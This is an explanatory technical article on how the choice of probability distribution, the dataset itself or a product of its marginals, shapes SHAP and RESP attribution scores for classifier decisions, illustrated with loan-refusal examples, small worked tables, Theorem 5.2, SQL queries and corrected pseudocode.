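# Which probability distribution to use for SHAP and RESP explanations: the dataset itself or a product of marginals

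## SHAP, RESP and the distributions they are computed over

An attribution score is a number that measures how much one part of a model's input contributed to the model's output. People who explain machine-learning models often want such scores for decisions about individuals, and a refused loan is a common example. *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (Bertossi, 2023) uses a bank client with the record John, 18, plumber, income 70K, Harlem, debt 10K, basic education. The bank's classifier, a program that assigns each record one of two labels, gives this record the label that means refusal. A good explanation would identify the value in John's record that was responsible for the refusal, or at least rank the values by their contribution.

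SHAP and RESP are two ways of producing that ranking. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, in 2017, using a formula from cooperative game theory. In *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020), Bertossi, Li and colleagues built RESP, short for responsibility, from an account of causation. Both scores can be computed without looking inside the classifier, by feeding in records and reading the labels it returns. But both also require a probability distribution over the clients who might have applied, which the classifier doesn't supply. Bertossi and colleagues used one distribution for SHAP and a different one for RESP, and wrote that their own results had forced them to. Judging that claim requires exact definitions, because much depends on what happens to a feature value once a score sets it aside.

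### Why a score needs a distribution

The simplest test of whether a value is responsible for a decision is to change it and see whether the decision changes. In Bertossi's example, John would get the loan if he were 25 and everything else stayed the same, so his age seems responsible for the refusal. But if 25 were the only age in the bank's files at which he would get the loan, this test would make age look far more important than it is. Bertossi proposes averaging the label over all the values that age could take, which requires choosing a weight for each value. Equal weights are one option, but a strange one when some values are common and others very rare.

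The 2020 paper illustrates the point about weights with Alice, a client who is refused a loan in the United States. A clerk searches millions of past customers and finds one who got the loan and matches Alice in everything except place of birth, which was Luxembourg. Strictly speaking, changing Alice's birthplace to Luxembourg reverses the decision, but this is a poor explanation for her because the bank also refused the vast majority of customers who differ from her only in birthplace. A distribution that gives Luxembourg its true, tiny share keeps the score for birthplace small.

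SHAP treats feature values as unknown rather than different, but it also needs a distribution. Suppose a classifier takes seven features and the bank knows only a client's age and income. The classifier can't run on two features, so the other five values have to be filled in many times and the resulting labels averaged. The distribution determines which combinations of values are included and how much weight each gets.

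### The classifier and two distributions

The classifier L takes n features, each with a finite number of possible values. An entity e is an input to the classifier, written as a list of n feature values, and e* is the entity whose label we want to explain. In the 2020 paper, L(e) = 1 is the bad outcome, a refused loan, and L(e) = 0 is the good one. The definitions also work for a classifier that returns a number instead of a label.

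Ideally the distribution would describe the whole population of applicants, but a bank has only a dataset. Bertossi and colleagues hold that a sample does not allow proper estimates of the many conditional averages that the two scores require. They therefore build a distribution from the dataset itself, in two simple ways.

The *empirical distribution* gives each entity a probability equal to its share of the rows in the dataset, so an entity that fills 3 rows out of 1,000 has probability 0.003. It preserves any connection between features. For example, if young clients in the data have low incomes, they also have low incomes in the distribution. However, an entity missing from the dataset has probability zero, even if it is quite ordinary.

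The *product distribution* keeps only the frequencies of single values and multiplies them:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = p(F_1 = x_1) \cdot p(F_2 = x_2) \cdots p(F_n = x_n)$$

A draw from the product of marginals picks each feature's value independently, according to how often that value occurs in the data. Each feature therefore keeps its observed frequencies, but any dependence between features is lost, and every combination of observed values has a positive probability. If 1 client in 100 is 18 and 1 in 200 is a surgeon, the probability of drawing an 18-year-old surgeon is 1 in 20,000.

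### COUNTER and RESP

RESP descends from work by Halpern and Pearl on what makes something an actual cause of an outcome, and from a measure of degree that Chockler and Halpern added. Its simplest ingredient is the *counterfactual cause*: a feature F together with a new value v such that setting F to v in e*, with all else left alone, turns the label from 1 to 0. Whether F has such a value is a yes-or-no matter. The COUNTER score makes a quantity of it by redrawing F at random:

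$$\mathrm{COUNTER}(e^*, F) = L(e^*) - \mathbb{E}\left[\,L(e) \mid e \text{ agrees with } e^* \text{ on every feature except } F\,\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over the chosen distribution, and the upright bar means "given that". The term after the minus sign is the average label among entities that match e* everywhere except possibly at F. With labels of 0 and 1 and L(e*) = 1, COUNTER is the probability that the redraw turns a refusal into an approval. The redraw can also return the value that F already has, so if F has two values, one that leads to approval and one that leads to refusal, COUNTER equals the probability of the value that leads to approval rather than 1.

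Some features cannot reverse the decision alone, and for some entities no single feature can. Alice is 30. Suppose the bank would still refuse her if she were 35, or if her number of credit inquiries in the last seven days were 0, but would give her the loan if both were true. Her number of inquiries is then an *actual cause* of the refusal, and age is the *contingency set*, the other features that must change first, without changing the label, before a change in the feature of interest reverses the decision. The label must not change at that first step because, if the change in age got Alice the loan by itself, the reversal would be due to her age rather than her inquiries.

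*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) illustrates Chockler and Halpern's responsibility measure with an entity that has four binary features, (1, 0, 0, 1), and the label 0, which is to be explained. The responsibility of a cause is 1/(1 + |Γ|), where Γ is its smallest contingency set and |Γ| is the number of features in that set. Flipping feature 1 alone changes the label, so its contingency set is empty and its responsibility is 1. The label does not change if feature 2 is flipped alone or if features 3 and 4 are flipped together, but it changes if all three are flipped. Features 3 and 4 therefore form a contingency set for feature 2, which has responsibility 1/3, provided no smaller contingency set would do. The calculation uses no probabilities because a binary feature has only one other value to try.

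RESP joins this discount for needing company to the average in COUNTER. Take a contingency set Γ and new values w for its features, write e′ for the entity that results from putting w into e*, and require that L(e′) = L(e*). Then

$$\mathrm{RESP}(e^*, F, \Gamma, w) = \frac{L(e') - \mathbb{E}\left[\,L(e'') \mid e'' \text{ agrees with } e' \text{ on every feature except } F\,\right]}{1 + |\Gamma|}$$

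The computation starts with an empty Γ, where the formula is just COUNTER. If COUNTER is non-zero, it is the RESP score. Otherwise, the search continues with contingency sets of one feature, then two, and so on, stopping at the smallest size that yields a non-zero score. The largest score at that size is RESP(e*, F). The 2020 definition takes the maximum over the values w and refers to "the smallest set" as though there could be only one. Bertossi's 2023 restatement also takes the maximum over all contingency sets of the smallest size, which settles ties.

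In Bertossi's example, John gets the loan if he moves to Brooklyn and his income rises to 80K, but neither change is enough alone. Suppose that a redraw of income gives 80K with probability 0.2 and that no other income would help. With Γ = {Location} and w = Brooklyn, the average label after the redraw is 0.8, so the numerator is 0.2, and dividing it by 1 + 1 gives John's income a score of 0.1.

RESP uses the smallest contingency set size that gives a nonzero score, so a feature that can change the decision alone may rank below one that can't. If redrawing Alice's birthplace would get her the loan once in 10,000 tries, its RESP score is 0.0001, even if some contingency set would have given a much higher score. John's income scores a thousand times higher, although changing it alone has no effect. This can happen because the smallest size is found separately for each feature and only determines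 which of that feature's scores are considered.

### SHAP

The Shapley value, from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley, divides what a group earns together among its members. Let the members arrive one at a time in random order, note by how much each arrival raises the group's earnings, and average over all possible orders. In SHAP the members are the feature values of e*, and the "earnings" of a set S of features are the average label for someone who knows only those features of e*:

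$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,L(e) \mid e_S = e^*_S\,\right]$$

Here $e_S$ means the part of e that covers the features in S. With nothing known, v is the average label over the whole distribution. With everything known, it is L(e*). Write Pre(F, π) for the set of features that come before F in an order π. The score of F is then its average contribution over all n! orders:

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(e^*, F) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[\, v\big(\mathrm{Pre}(F,\pi) \cup \{F\}\big) - v\big(\mathrm{Pre}(F,\pi)\big) \Big]$$

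Many orders put the same features ahead of F, so it saves work to sum over sets:

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(e^*, F) = \sum_{S \not\ni F} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \Big[\, v(S \cup \{F\}) - v(S) \Big]$$

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the counting argument behind the weights. Of the n! orders of the features, |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! put exactly the members of S before F, since those members can be arranged in |S|! ways and the features after F in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. John's record has seven features, so for his income and S = {Location}, Bertossi calculates the weight as 1!·5!/7! = 1/42. This weight multiplies a difference: the average label among clients who live in Harlem and earn 70K, minus the average label among all clients who live in Harlem.

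The six such one-feature sets for income have a combined weight of 6/42, or 1/7. In general, the sets with a given number of known features have a combined weight of 1/n. The 2020 paper calls the part of the score that comes from sets of size ℓ the SHAP score at *level* ℓ. At the top level, n − 1, every feature but F is known, and the bracket is L(e*) minus the average label after a redraw of F. This difference is COUNTER, so the top level of SHAP equals COUNTER divided by n, as long as both use the same distribution. Bertossi and colleagues take this link as a sign of how different the scores are, since COUNTER corresponds to only one of SHAP's n levels.

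In any single order the contributions add up step by step from v with nothing known to v with everything known. The SHAP scores of all features therefore have a fixed total:

$$\sum_{F} \mathrm{SHAP}(e^*, F) = L(e^*) - \mathbb{E}[L(e)]$$

The last term is an average over the distribution, so changing the distribution changes both the total that SHAP divides among the features and how it is divided. RESP scores need not add up to any such total. A SHAP score can be negative when knowing a feature's value lowers the expected label. For example, if the bank refused an applicant whose income usually goes with approval, that income may have a negative score. For an entity with label 1, COUNTER and RESP scores cannot be negative.

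### Which distribution, and which way of drawing

Defining v(S) involves two choices that are easy to confuse: which distribution to use, and whether to condition on the known features when filling in the absent ones. Suppose the bank uses its dataset and knows only that John is 18. It can fill in his other six features from the records of its 18-year-old clients, or it can copy all six from a randomly chosen client of any age and set the age to 18. Both methods use the dataset as the distribution, but only the first takes John's age into account when filling in the other values.

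Filling in from the 18-year-olds gives *conditional SHAP*, and the formula for v(S) above is of this kind. Copying from any client gives *interventional SHAP*, which replaces v(S) with

$$v_{\mathrm{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,L(e^*_S,\, e_{\bar S})\,\right]$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features and e is a random entity that supplies values for those features only. The absent values come together from one entity, so whatever links exist among them survive, while their links to the known features do not. Some papers write the same thing in the notation of causal inference. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), for instance, uses Pearl's "do" operator to mark that the known features are set by hand rather than observed.

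*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) separates the choice between a conditional and an interventional method from the choice of distribution. Its conditional method is Conditional Expectations Shapley, and its interventional method is Random Baseline Shapley. Both take the distribution as an input, which may be the training data, the product of its marginals, or another distribution.

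The 2020 RESP paper defines a conditional form of SHAP, but readers today are more likely to meet the interventional form. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes the interventional value function as the most common one. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), it is the default in recent releases of widely used implementations such as TreeSHAP, a version for models made of decision trees. Researchers have disagreed for years about which form gives the better explanation.

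Under the product distribution there is nothing to dispute, because the two recipes coincide. Sundararajan and Najmi prove this for any distribution in which the features are independent, and the proof is short:

$$v_{\mathrm{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(e^*_S, e_{\bar S})\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[L(e^*_S, e_{\bar S}) \mid e_S = e^*_S\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[L(e) \mid e_S = e^*_S\right] = v(S)$$

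Adding the condition in the middle changes nothing, because under independence the values of the known features carry no information about the absent ones. When the condition holds, the entity that combines values from e* and e is e itself. In the bank example, if age is independent of every other feature, the 18-year-olds are a representative sample of all clients in every respect except age.

Interventional SHAP on a dataset differs from SHAP on the product distribution. Interventional SHAP breaks the dependence between known and absent features but keeps the dependence among the absent features, which the product distribution also breaks. Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference with two binary features that are always equal, (0,0) half the time and (1,1) half the time, and a model that multiplies them. The average output is 0.5 when both features are drawn jointly from the data, but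 0.25 when each is drawn from its own marginal, because both are then 1 only a quarter of the time. The entity (1,1) has output 1, so its scores must add up to 0.5 on the data and 0.75 on the product distribution. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) gives the same warning for models built by multiplying one-feature factors, where the product of the averages equals the average of the products only when the absent features are independent.

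Papers use "marginal" for different distributions, so the formula is a safer guide than the label. In the 2020 RESP paper, "marginal probability space" means the product distribution. In most writing on SHAP, "marginal" means interventional, with the absent features drawn jointly; Sarpong and Commey, for example, label that value function "marginal (interventional)". *Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists "product of marginals" and "joint marginal distribution" as different ways of removing features, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses "joint-marginal" for the product of single-feature marginals.

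| Distribution | Source of the absent values | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Rows that match the known values | Conditional SHAP |
| Empirical | Any row, absent values copied together | Interventional SHAP; often "marginal SHAP" |
| Product | Each feature's own frequencies (both recipes agree) | "Marginal probability space" in the 2020 RESP paper; "joint-marginal" in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* |

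### A ten-row example

A small example illustrates the differences. The dataset has two binary features, A and B, and ten rows: (1,1) four times, (0,0) four times, (1,0) once and (0,1) once. The model, L = A, returns the value of A, so B is an *unused feature*, meaning that its value never changes the output. The entity to explain is e* = (1,1), with label 1.

A is 1 in five of the ten rows, and so is B. Each value of each feature therefore has a frequency of 0.5, and the product distribution gives every combination a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

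| A | B | L = A | Rows | Empirical distribution | Product distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

All four combinations occur in the data, so neither distribution gives any entity a probability of zero. The two differ only in that A and B are dependent in the empirical distribution and independent in the product distribution. Suppose B = 1 is known and A is absent. In the empirical distribution, four of the five rows with B = 1 also have A = 1, so a conditional draw gives A = 1 with probability 0.8. An interventional draw takes A from all ten rows and gives A = 1 with probability 0.5, as does the product distribution.

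Interventional SHAP on the ten rows must match SHAP on the product distribution because the model uses only one feature, so dependence among absent features cannot affect its average output. Distinguishing the two requires a model that combines features, like the multiplication in Sundararajan and Najmi's example. The ten rows isolate the effect of conditioning the draw of A on a known B, in a model that doesn't use B.

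## Why RESP uses the product distribution

In the ten-row example, conditioning on B left five rows from which to draw A. COUNTER conditions on much more, because it fixes every feature of e* except the one being scored. To score John's age on its dataset, the bank has to find other records that match his on the other six features, which means plumbers in Harlem named John with an income of 70K, a debt of 10K and a basic education.

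If the dataset has no such row, the score is undefined because there is nothing to average. If John's own record is in the dataset and no other row matches it, the average label is his own. His age then scores 0, even if the classifier would approve him at every other age.

A single matching row with the opposite label can distort the score more. Suppose Alice is a new applicant, and the only past customer who matches her in everything but birthplace is the one from Luxembourg. The average is then taken over that customer alone, and birthplace gets a COUNTER of 1, the highest possible score. Bertossi and colleagues wanted a distribution to keep this explanation from ranking high. If the dataset is the distribution, that works only if it contains many other customers who match Alice in everything but birthplace and whom the bank refused.

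### Ten rows, then nine

These problems don't arise when the data are dense. For e* = (1,1) in the ten-row table, COUNTER(A) is easy to interpret on either distribution. On the empirical distribution it is 0.2, the share of clients with B = 1 who have A = 0. On the product distribution it is 0.5, the share of all clients who have A = 0.

The unused feature B has a COUNTER of 0 on both distributions. Its RESP score is also 0, because the only available contingency, A = 0, changes the label by itself.

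If we now delete the single row (0,1), every remaining row with B = 1 also has A = 1, so COUNTER(A) falls to 0 on the empirical distribution. RESP then uses the contingency set {B} and sets B to 0, which leaves the label at 1. Of the five rows with B = 0, only one has A = 1, so the average label is 0.2 and the score is (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4. Deleting one row doubles A's RESP score from 0.2 to 0.4, although the classifier is the same. On the product distribution, the score falls only from 0.5 to 4/9, or about 0.44.

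### Theorem 5.2

Theorem 5.2 of the 2020 paper limits how often a dataset can supply the near-matches that RESP needs. Let the dataset have N rows, and let |D_j| be the number of values that feature j takes in it. Draw e* at random, with every combination of values equally likely. The theorem concerns the probability that at least one feature of e* has a non-zero RESP score with a contingency set of at most c features:

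$$P \;\le\; \frac{N\,\big(1+\sum_j |D_j|\big)^{c+1}}{\prod_j |D_j|}$$

The proof starts from what a non-zero score requires. RESP changes the features in Γ to get e′, then compares L(e′) with the average label of the rows that match e′ everywhere except at F. The two can differ only if one of those rows, e″, has a different label from e′. Since e′ differs from e* only in Γ, the row e″ differs from e* in at most c + 1 features: those in Γ, plus F. (The published proof also requires e′ to be in the dataset. This is unnecessary, because the classifier supplies its label, and the rest of the argument doesn't use it.)

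It remains to bound the chance that a random entity lies so close to some row. Fix one row and a set J of features that are allowed to differ. Each feature k outside J matches the row with probability 1/|D_k|, so the probability that they all match is

$$\prod_{k \notin J} \frac{1}{|D_k|} \;=\; \frac{\prod_{j \in J} |D_j|}{\prod_k |D_k|}$$

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here the sum runs over every set J of up to c + 1 features. The numerators add up to at most (1 + Σ|D_j|)^(c+1), because expanding that power gives every product of up to c + 1 different domain sizes, plus extra terms. Applying the union bound again to the N rows multiplies the result by N, which completes the proof. The sum in the paper mistakenly covers only sets of size at most c. The proof also needs sets of size c + 1, which the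 exponent already accounts for.

Bertossi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 30 features of 10 values each, 10,000 rows and c = 8:

$$\frac{10^4 \cdot 301^9}{10^{30}} \approx 2 \cdot 10^{-4}$$

The paper and the version that Bertossi and colleagues published in the workshop proceedings both give the bound as 2·10⁻⁵, which is ten times too small. Their simplified formula is 300^(c+1) · 10⁻²⁶, and since 300⁹ is about 1.97·10²², it also gives roughly 2·10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 50,000.

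The error does not affect the conclusion, because the bound is very loose in this example. By a direct count, about 5.8·10¹⁵ of the 10³⁰ possible entities differ from a given row in at most nine features, so ten thousand rows can cover a share of at most 5.8·10⁻¹¹. The same kind of count shows that more than four in five random entities share at most eleven of their thirty values with any row in the data. A non-zero score for such an entity would need a contingency set of at least 18 features. Bertossi and colleagues regard even sets of about eight as meaningless, and it is hard to see how a client could use the information that her income would matter if eighteen other features were different.

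### How far the theorem reaches

A uniform draw gives a rare occupation the same chance as a common one and treats age, income and debt as independent. Real applicants mostly have common values, and their age, income and debt are related, so a new applicant is more likely than a uniformly drawn entity to closely match someone in the dataset. The theorem doesn't quantify this difference. Bertossi and colleagues motivate the theorem with a new, random customer of the bank, but that customer comes from the population rather than a uniform draw.

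The bound is uninformative for small tables. With 10 binary features, 1,000 rows and an empty contingency set, it is 1,000 · 21/1,024, or about 20.5, and a probability can't exceed 1. If each row were drawn uniformly at random from the 1,024 possible entities, any given entity would appear in the data with probability 0.62. Each entity has ten neighbours that differ from it in one feature, and at least one of them would almost always be in the data.

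Lackner (2023) implemented COUNTER and RESP in Python for a diploma thesis at TU Wien, *Score-based Explanations of Classification Outcomes and Answers to Database Queries*, and ran them on the empirical distribution, the product distribution and a uniform one. One of his datasets describes 1,000 real German loan applicants. He explained the rejections of 66 people twice, once with 9 features and once with 20.

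With 9 features he obtained scores on all three distributions, but the empirical scores often differed greatly from the other two. He attributes this to the size of the dataset, since a modified applicant rarely appears among 1,000 records. With 20 features he couldn't compute the empirical scores, because they would have required too many contingency sets. The code is deliberately simple and ran on an ordinary laptop, so a faster program might have finished. But the search moves to larger contingency sets only when smaller ones give nothing. The theorem predicts this failure for random entities, and here it seems to affect people who were actually in the data.

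More rows wouldn't always help, though. Another of Lackner's datasets covers 748 blood donors and includes both the number of donations and the total volume of blood given. Each donation appears to be 250 c.c., since his example donor gave 2,750 c.c. in 11 donations. He also grouped the two features at matching points, so that fewer than 3 donations goes with less than 501 c.c., and so on. If every donation is 250 c.c., two donors can't be in different donation groups but the same volume group, and even a dataset of a million donors would have no row for COUNTER to use. Sparse data explain most of RESP's trouble on the empirical distribution, but features that determine each other cause the same trouble at any sample size. The product distribution supplies the missing entities, but only by including impossible inputs.

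### What the product distribution changes

Under the product distribution, the values of the other features carry no information about F, so the condition in COUNTER drops out. Write e*[F := x] for the entity e* with F set to x. The average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,L(e) \mid e \text{ agrees with } e^* \text{ except at } F\,\right] = \sum_{x} L\big(e^*[F := x]\big)\; p(F = x)$$

RESP uses the dataset only for the frequency of each value of F. The classifier provides the labels, even for entities that aren't in the dataset. In the Luxembourg case, the classifier labels a version of Alice for each birthplace in the data, and the Luxembourg version is weighted by the share of customers born there.

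An interventional draw from the dataset itself gives the same sum. Suppose the bank copies F's value from a randomly chosen row and keeps everything else as in e*. F then takes the value x with probability p(F = x), even if the features are dependent. Interventional SHAP can give different scores on the dataset and on the product distribution because it draws several absent features together. COUNTER draws only one feature, and so does RESP, since it fixes the values in the contingency set instead of drawing them. RESP therefore gives exactly the same scores on the empirical distribution as on the product distribution, as long as it doesn't condition.

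This narrows what Theorem 5.2 rules out, because the theorem is about looking for matching rows. Bertossi and colleagues wrote COUNTER and RESP as conditional averages, so on a dataset their formulas require matching rows. But the idea behind the scores is a counterfactual intervention, which changes a value and leaves the rest of the entity unchanged. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (Bertossi, 2020) describes the RESP procedure this way. An intervention needs a value to try and a weight for it, and the frequencies of single values provide both.

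### The algorithm

To compute COUNTER for feature i, the algorithm calls the classifier once for each value that the feature takes in the data, then adds up the labels, weighting each by the frequency of its value. This takes at most |D_i| calls. With 30 features of 10 values each, scoring them all takes at most 300 calls, even though there are 10³⁰ possible entities.

If the result is zero, the search through contingency sets begins. A small classifier from Lackner's thesis shows the steps. It has two features, A and B, each with values from 0 to 3. The entity to explain is (0,0), which has label 1.

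| | B = 0 | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A = 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all values are equally frequent, the algorithm scores B by averaging the labels in the row A = 0. These are 1, 0, 1, 1, with an average of 3/4, so B scores 1/4 and needs no contingency set. To score A, the algorithm uses the column B = 0. Every label there is 1, so COUNTER(A) is 0, and the algorithm then tries the contingency set {B}.

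Setting B to 1 changes the label to 0 before A has changed, so the definition excludes it. Setting B to 2 keeps the label at 1, but no value of A then changes it. Setting B to 3 also keeps the label at 1, and three of the four values of A then change it to 0. The numerator is 3/4, and dividing by 1 + 1 gives A a score of 3/8. A scores higher than B, although changing B alone can reverse the decision.

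Bertossi and colleagues also show how a database can do this computation in SQL, the standard database query language. They first build a small table for each feature, listing its values and how often each occurs. One query then handles a whole contingency set. The query below scores feature 3 with the contingency set {1, 4}. The tables D1, D3 and D4 hold the values `v` and counts `n`, M is the number of rows in the data, and e2, e3, e5 and so on are the values of e*.

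```sql
WITH tried AS (
  SELECT a.v AS w1, b.v AS w4,
         SUM(L(a.v, e2, f.v, b.v, e5, ...) * f.n) / M AS average
  FROM D1 a, D4 b, D3 f
  GROUP BY a.v, b.v
  HAVING L(a.v, e2, e3, b.v, e5, ...) = 1
)
SELECT MAX(1 - average) / 3 FROM tried;
```

The query pairs every value of feature 1 with every value of feature 4 and averages the label over feature 3 for each pair. The HAVING line keeps only the pairs that leave the original label of 1 unchanged. The last line takes the best remaining pair's score and divides it by 3, which is 1 + |Γ|. The paper's sketch differs slightly because it multiplies the label by a sum of counts, where standard SQL needs a sum of products.

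The query also includes pairs in which feature 1 or feature 4 keeps its original value, which Lackner's definition of RESP does not allow. These pairs don't affect the result here, because each is equivalent to a smaller contingency set, and the search reaches size two only after all the smaller sets have scored zero.

The number of classifier calls grows quickly with the size of the contingency set. In the example with 30 features and 10 values, trying every set of one other feature takes 2,900 calls for each feature scored. Sets of two take 406,000, and sets of three take about 36.5 million. Bertossi and colleagues stopped at sets of one feature in their experiments, which left some entities without an explanation.

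### Contingency values carry no probability

The distribution affects a RESP score only when F is redrawn. The contingency values are chosen to maximize the score, so their frequency doesn't matter as long as each occurs in the data. In Lackner's example, A's score of 3/8 comes from the contingency B = 3, and it would still be 3/8 if only one row in a million had that value. But if B = 1 were that rare, B's score would fall from 1/4 to one in a million, because the redraw has to produce B = 1.

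This weakens the protection that the Luxembourg example was meant to show. Suppose Alice would get the loan if she were born in Luxembourg and had no recent credit inquiries, but neither change is enough alone, and no other changes would help. Suppose also that 30% of customers have no recent inquiries and 1 in 10,000 were born in Luxembourg. Her birthplace then scores 0.0001/2, or 0.00005, which is suitably small. But her inquiries score 0.3/2, or 0.15, because RESP changes her birthplace to Luxembourg without accounting for how rare that is. Her inquiries therefore score 3,000 times higher than her birthplace, even though she needs both changes to get the loan. If the bank tells Alice that her inquiries were the reason, it is relying on the same unrepresentative customer as before.

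A feature's RESP score on the product distribution therefore depends on the frequencies of that feature alone, which matters when those frequencies are uncertain.

### The cost of the search

Bertossi and colleagues report that COUNTER is usually non-zero in practice, and then the search for contingency sets never starts. Lackner's results show that this depends on the classifier. For the blood donors, he grouped the four features into 400 possible combinations, and his classifier gave 393 of them the same label. COUNTER was almost always 0 because the other seven have at most 98 neighbours that differ from them in one feature, so at most 98 of the 1,572 COUNTER scores could be non-zero. RESP was no faster than SHAP on this dataset.

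The loan data caused fewer problems. With 9 features, changing any one of savings, checking account or loan duration could reverse the decision for almost every applicant. With 20 features, some features had a COUNTER of 0 for nearly every applicant, but changing one other feature as well was usually enough to give those features a non-zero RESP score.

If the size of the contingency sets is capped, the number of classifier calls grows only polynomially with the number of features. Without a cap the problem is hard, even for yes-or-no features. Any logical formula over such features can be turned into a classifier by adding one more feature X and approving only clients who have X = 1 and satisfy the formula. A client with X = 0 is refused, and no change to the other features can alter that while X stays at 0, so every combination of their values is an allowed contingency. X therefore has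 a non-zero score for this client exactly when some combination satisfies the formula. Deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is an NP-complete problem, one whose solutions are easy to check but for which nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case.

Lackner calls RESP NP-complete because the worst case requires testing all values of all features. That explains why one method is slow but doesn't rule out a faster one. The construction with X supplies the missing argument, at least for deciding whether a score is non-zero. Bertossi's 2020 survey also describes COUNTER as easier to compute than SHAP but RESP as intractable in general. In 2026 Bertossi again called responsibility intractable even for binary features, citing his own 2023 work, and wrote that extending this to features with more values needs further study.

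Lackner's program can cap the size of the contingency sets. The printed COUNTER function returns the average label without subtracting it from L(e*), so anyone who reuses the code should check it. Lackner wrote the program in Python because Bertossi's earlier implementation could compute only the simpler score 1/(1 + |Γ|). That implementation uses answer-set programming, in which the user states the conditions a solution must meet and a solver finds the solutions. Lackner tried a probabilistic extension of one such solver, but it couldn't use the probabilities in further calculations.

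Bertossi's 2026 paper suggests borrowing algorithms from fault diagnosis, where engineers look for minimal diagnoses, the smallest sets of components whose failure would explain a machine's behaviour. He states that, for a common kind of fault model, removing a component from each minimal diagnosis that contains it gives exactly that component's minimal contingency sets. An earlier, similar link produced algorithms for responsibility in databases. For classifiers, he has so far worked out the link only in examples with binary features. The diagnosis algorithms would speed up the search for Γ, but computing RESP would still require averaging over F's values for each contingency they found.

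## How SHAP works on the empirical distribution

COUNTER needs rows that match e* on every feature but one. SHAP uses such rows too, but most of its comparisons require fewer matching values. For example, when nothing else is known, the contribution of John's age is the average label of the bank's 18-year-olds minus the average label of all its clients. Even a small dataset usually has rows for both averages.

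### Averaging over matching rows

On the empirical distribution, v(S) is the average label of the rows that share e*'s values on every feature in S. Adding a feature to S can only remove rows, because a client who matches John on age and income also matches him on age alone.

Sundararajan and Najmi turn this into an algorithm that takes the features in some order, starts with the whole dataset, and at each step deletes the rows that differ from e* on the next feature. The resulting change in the average label of the remaining rows is that feature's contribution in that order. Averaging a feature's contributions over a random sample of orders estimates its SHAP score.

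Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, call the remaining rows a cohort and their method cohort Shapley. When all features are categorical, cohort Shapley is the same as conditional SHAP on the empirical distribution. They stress that it uses only real rows, so no impossible input can affect a score. It needs only the model's outputs for the rows in the data, not the model itself. This let them study COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, which they could not run. RESP can't work this way because it needs labels for altered entities.

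In the ten-row example, there are four sets of known features:

| Known features | Matching rows | Average label v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.5 |
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0.8 |
| A and B | 4 | 1 |

If A comes first, it raises the average from 0.5 to 1, and B then adds nothing. If B comes first, it raises the average to 0.8, and A adds the remaining 0.2. Averaging over the two orders gives

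$$\mathrm{SHAP}(A) = \frac{0.5 + 0.2}{2} = 0.35, \qquad \mathrm{SHAP}(B) = \frac{0.3 + 0}{2} = 0.15$$

The scores add up to 0.5, which is the label of e* minus the average label. B has a positive score, although the model doesn't use it, because most clients with B = 1 also have A = 1.

### The pruned search

With n features there are 2ⁿ sets of known features. Bertossi and colleagues compute the average for each set with one database query. For a set containing features 1 and 4, the query is

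```sql
SELECT AVG(L(F1, ..., Fn)) FROM T WHERE F1 = e1 AND F4 = e4;
```

Each query reads the whole dataset, which the paper describes as impractical beyond about 20 features, where there are roughly a million feature sets. It uses a shortcut from the Apriori algorithm, a 1994 method for mining association rules in large databases. If all the rows that match e* on S have the same label as e*, adding features to S can't change the average, so the search can skip every larger set that contains S.

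This shortcut made it possible to handle up to 30 features. On a credit dataset with 23 features, which have about 8.4 million subsets, the search averaged 19.8 seconds per entity. It still takes exponential time in the worst case, and *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that computing exact SHAP scores on the empirical distribution is hard in general.

The pseudocode in the 2020 paper has a mistake. To avoid visiting a set twice, it adds only features that come later in the list than those already in the set. With the order A, B, it starts with the empty set and moves to {A}. The average there is already 1, so it doesn't go on to {A, B}. It then visits {B} but can't add A, which comes earlier in the list, so it never stores a value for {A, B}.

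The second half of the pseudocode adds up the contributions and skips any that involve a set without a stored value. It therefore drops A's contribution after B, which is 0.2 with a weight of 1/2. A gets 0.25 instead of 0.35, and the two scores add up to only 0.4. If the columns are in the order B, A, the search reaches {A, B}, and the pseudocode gives A the correct score of 0.35.

If a dropped contribution isn't zero, all the matching rows have e*'s label once the feature's value is known. For a refused client, these contributions are all positive, so the pseudocode can only make scores too low. It never changes the score of the feature listed last.

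The repair is to use L(e*) as the average for every set that the search skipped. In outline:

```
search(S, rows, later):
    v[S] = average label of rows
    if any row has a label other than L(e*):
        for each feature f in later:
            search(S + f, rows that match e* on f, features after f)

SHAP(F) = sum over every stored S without F of
          weight(S) * (v[S + F] - v[S]),
          using L(e*) for v[S + F] if it is not stored
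```

A set S that is itself missing from the store needs no repair, because its average is L(e*) both before and after F is added, which makes F's contribution zero.

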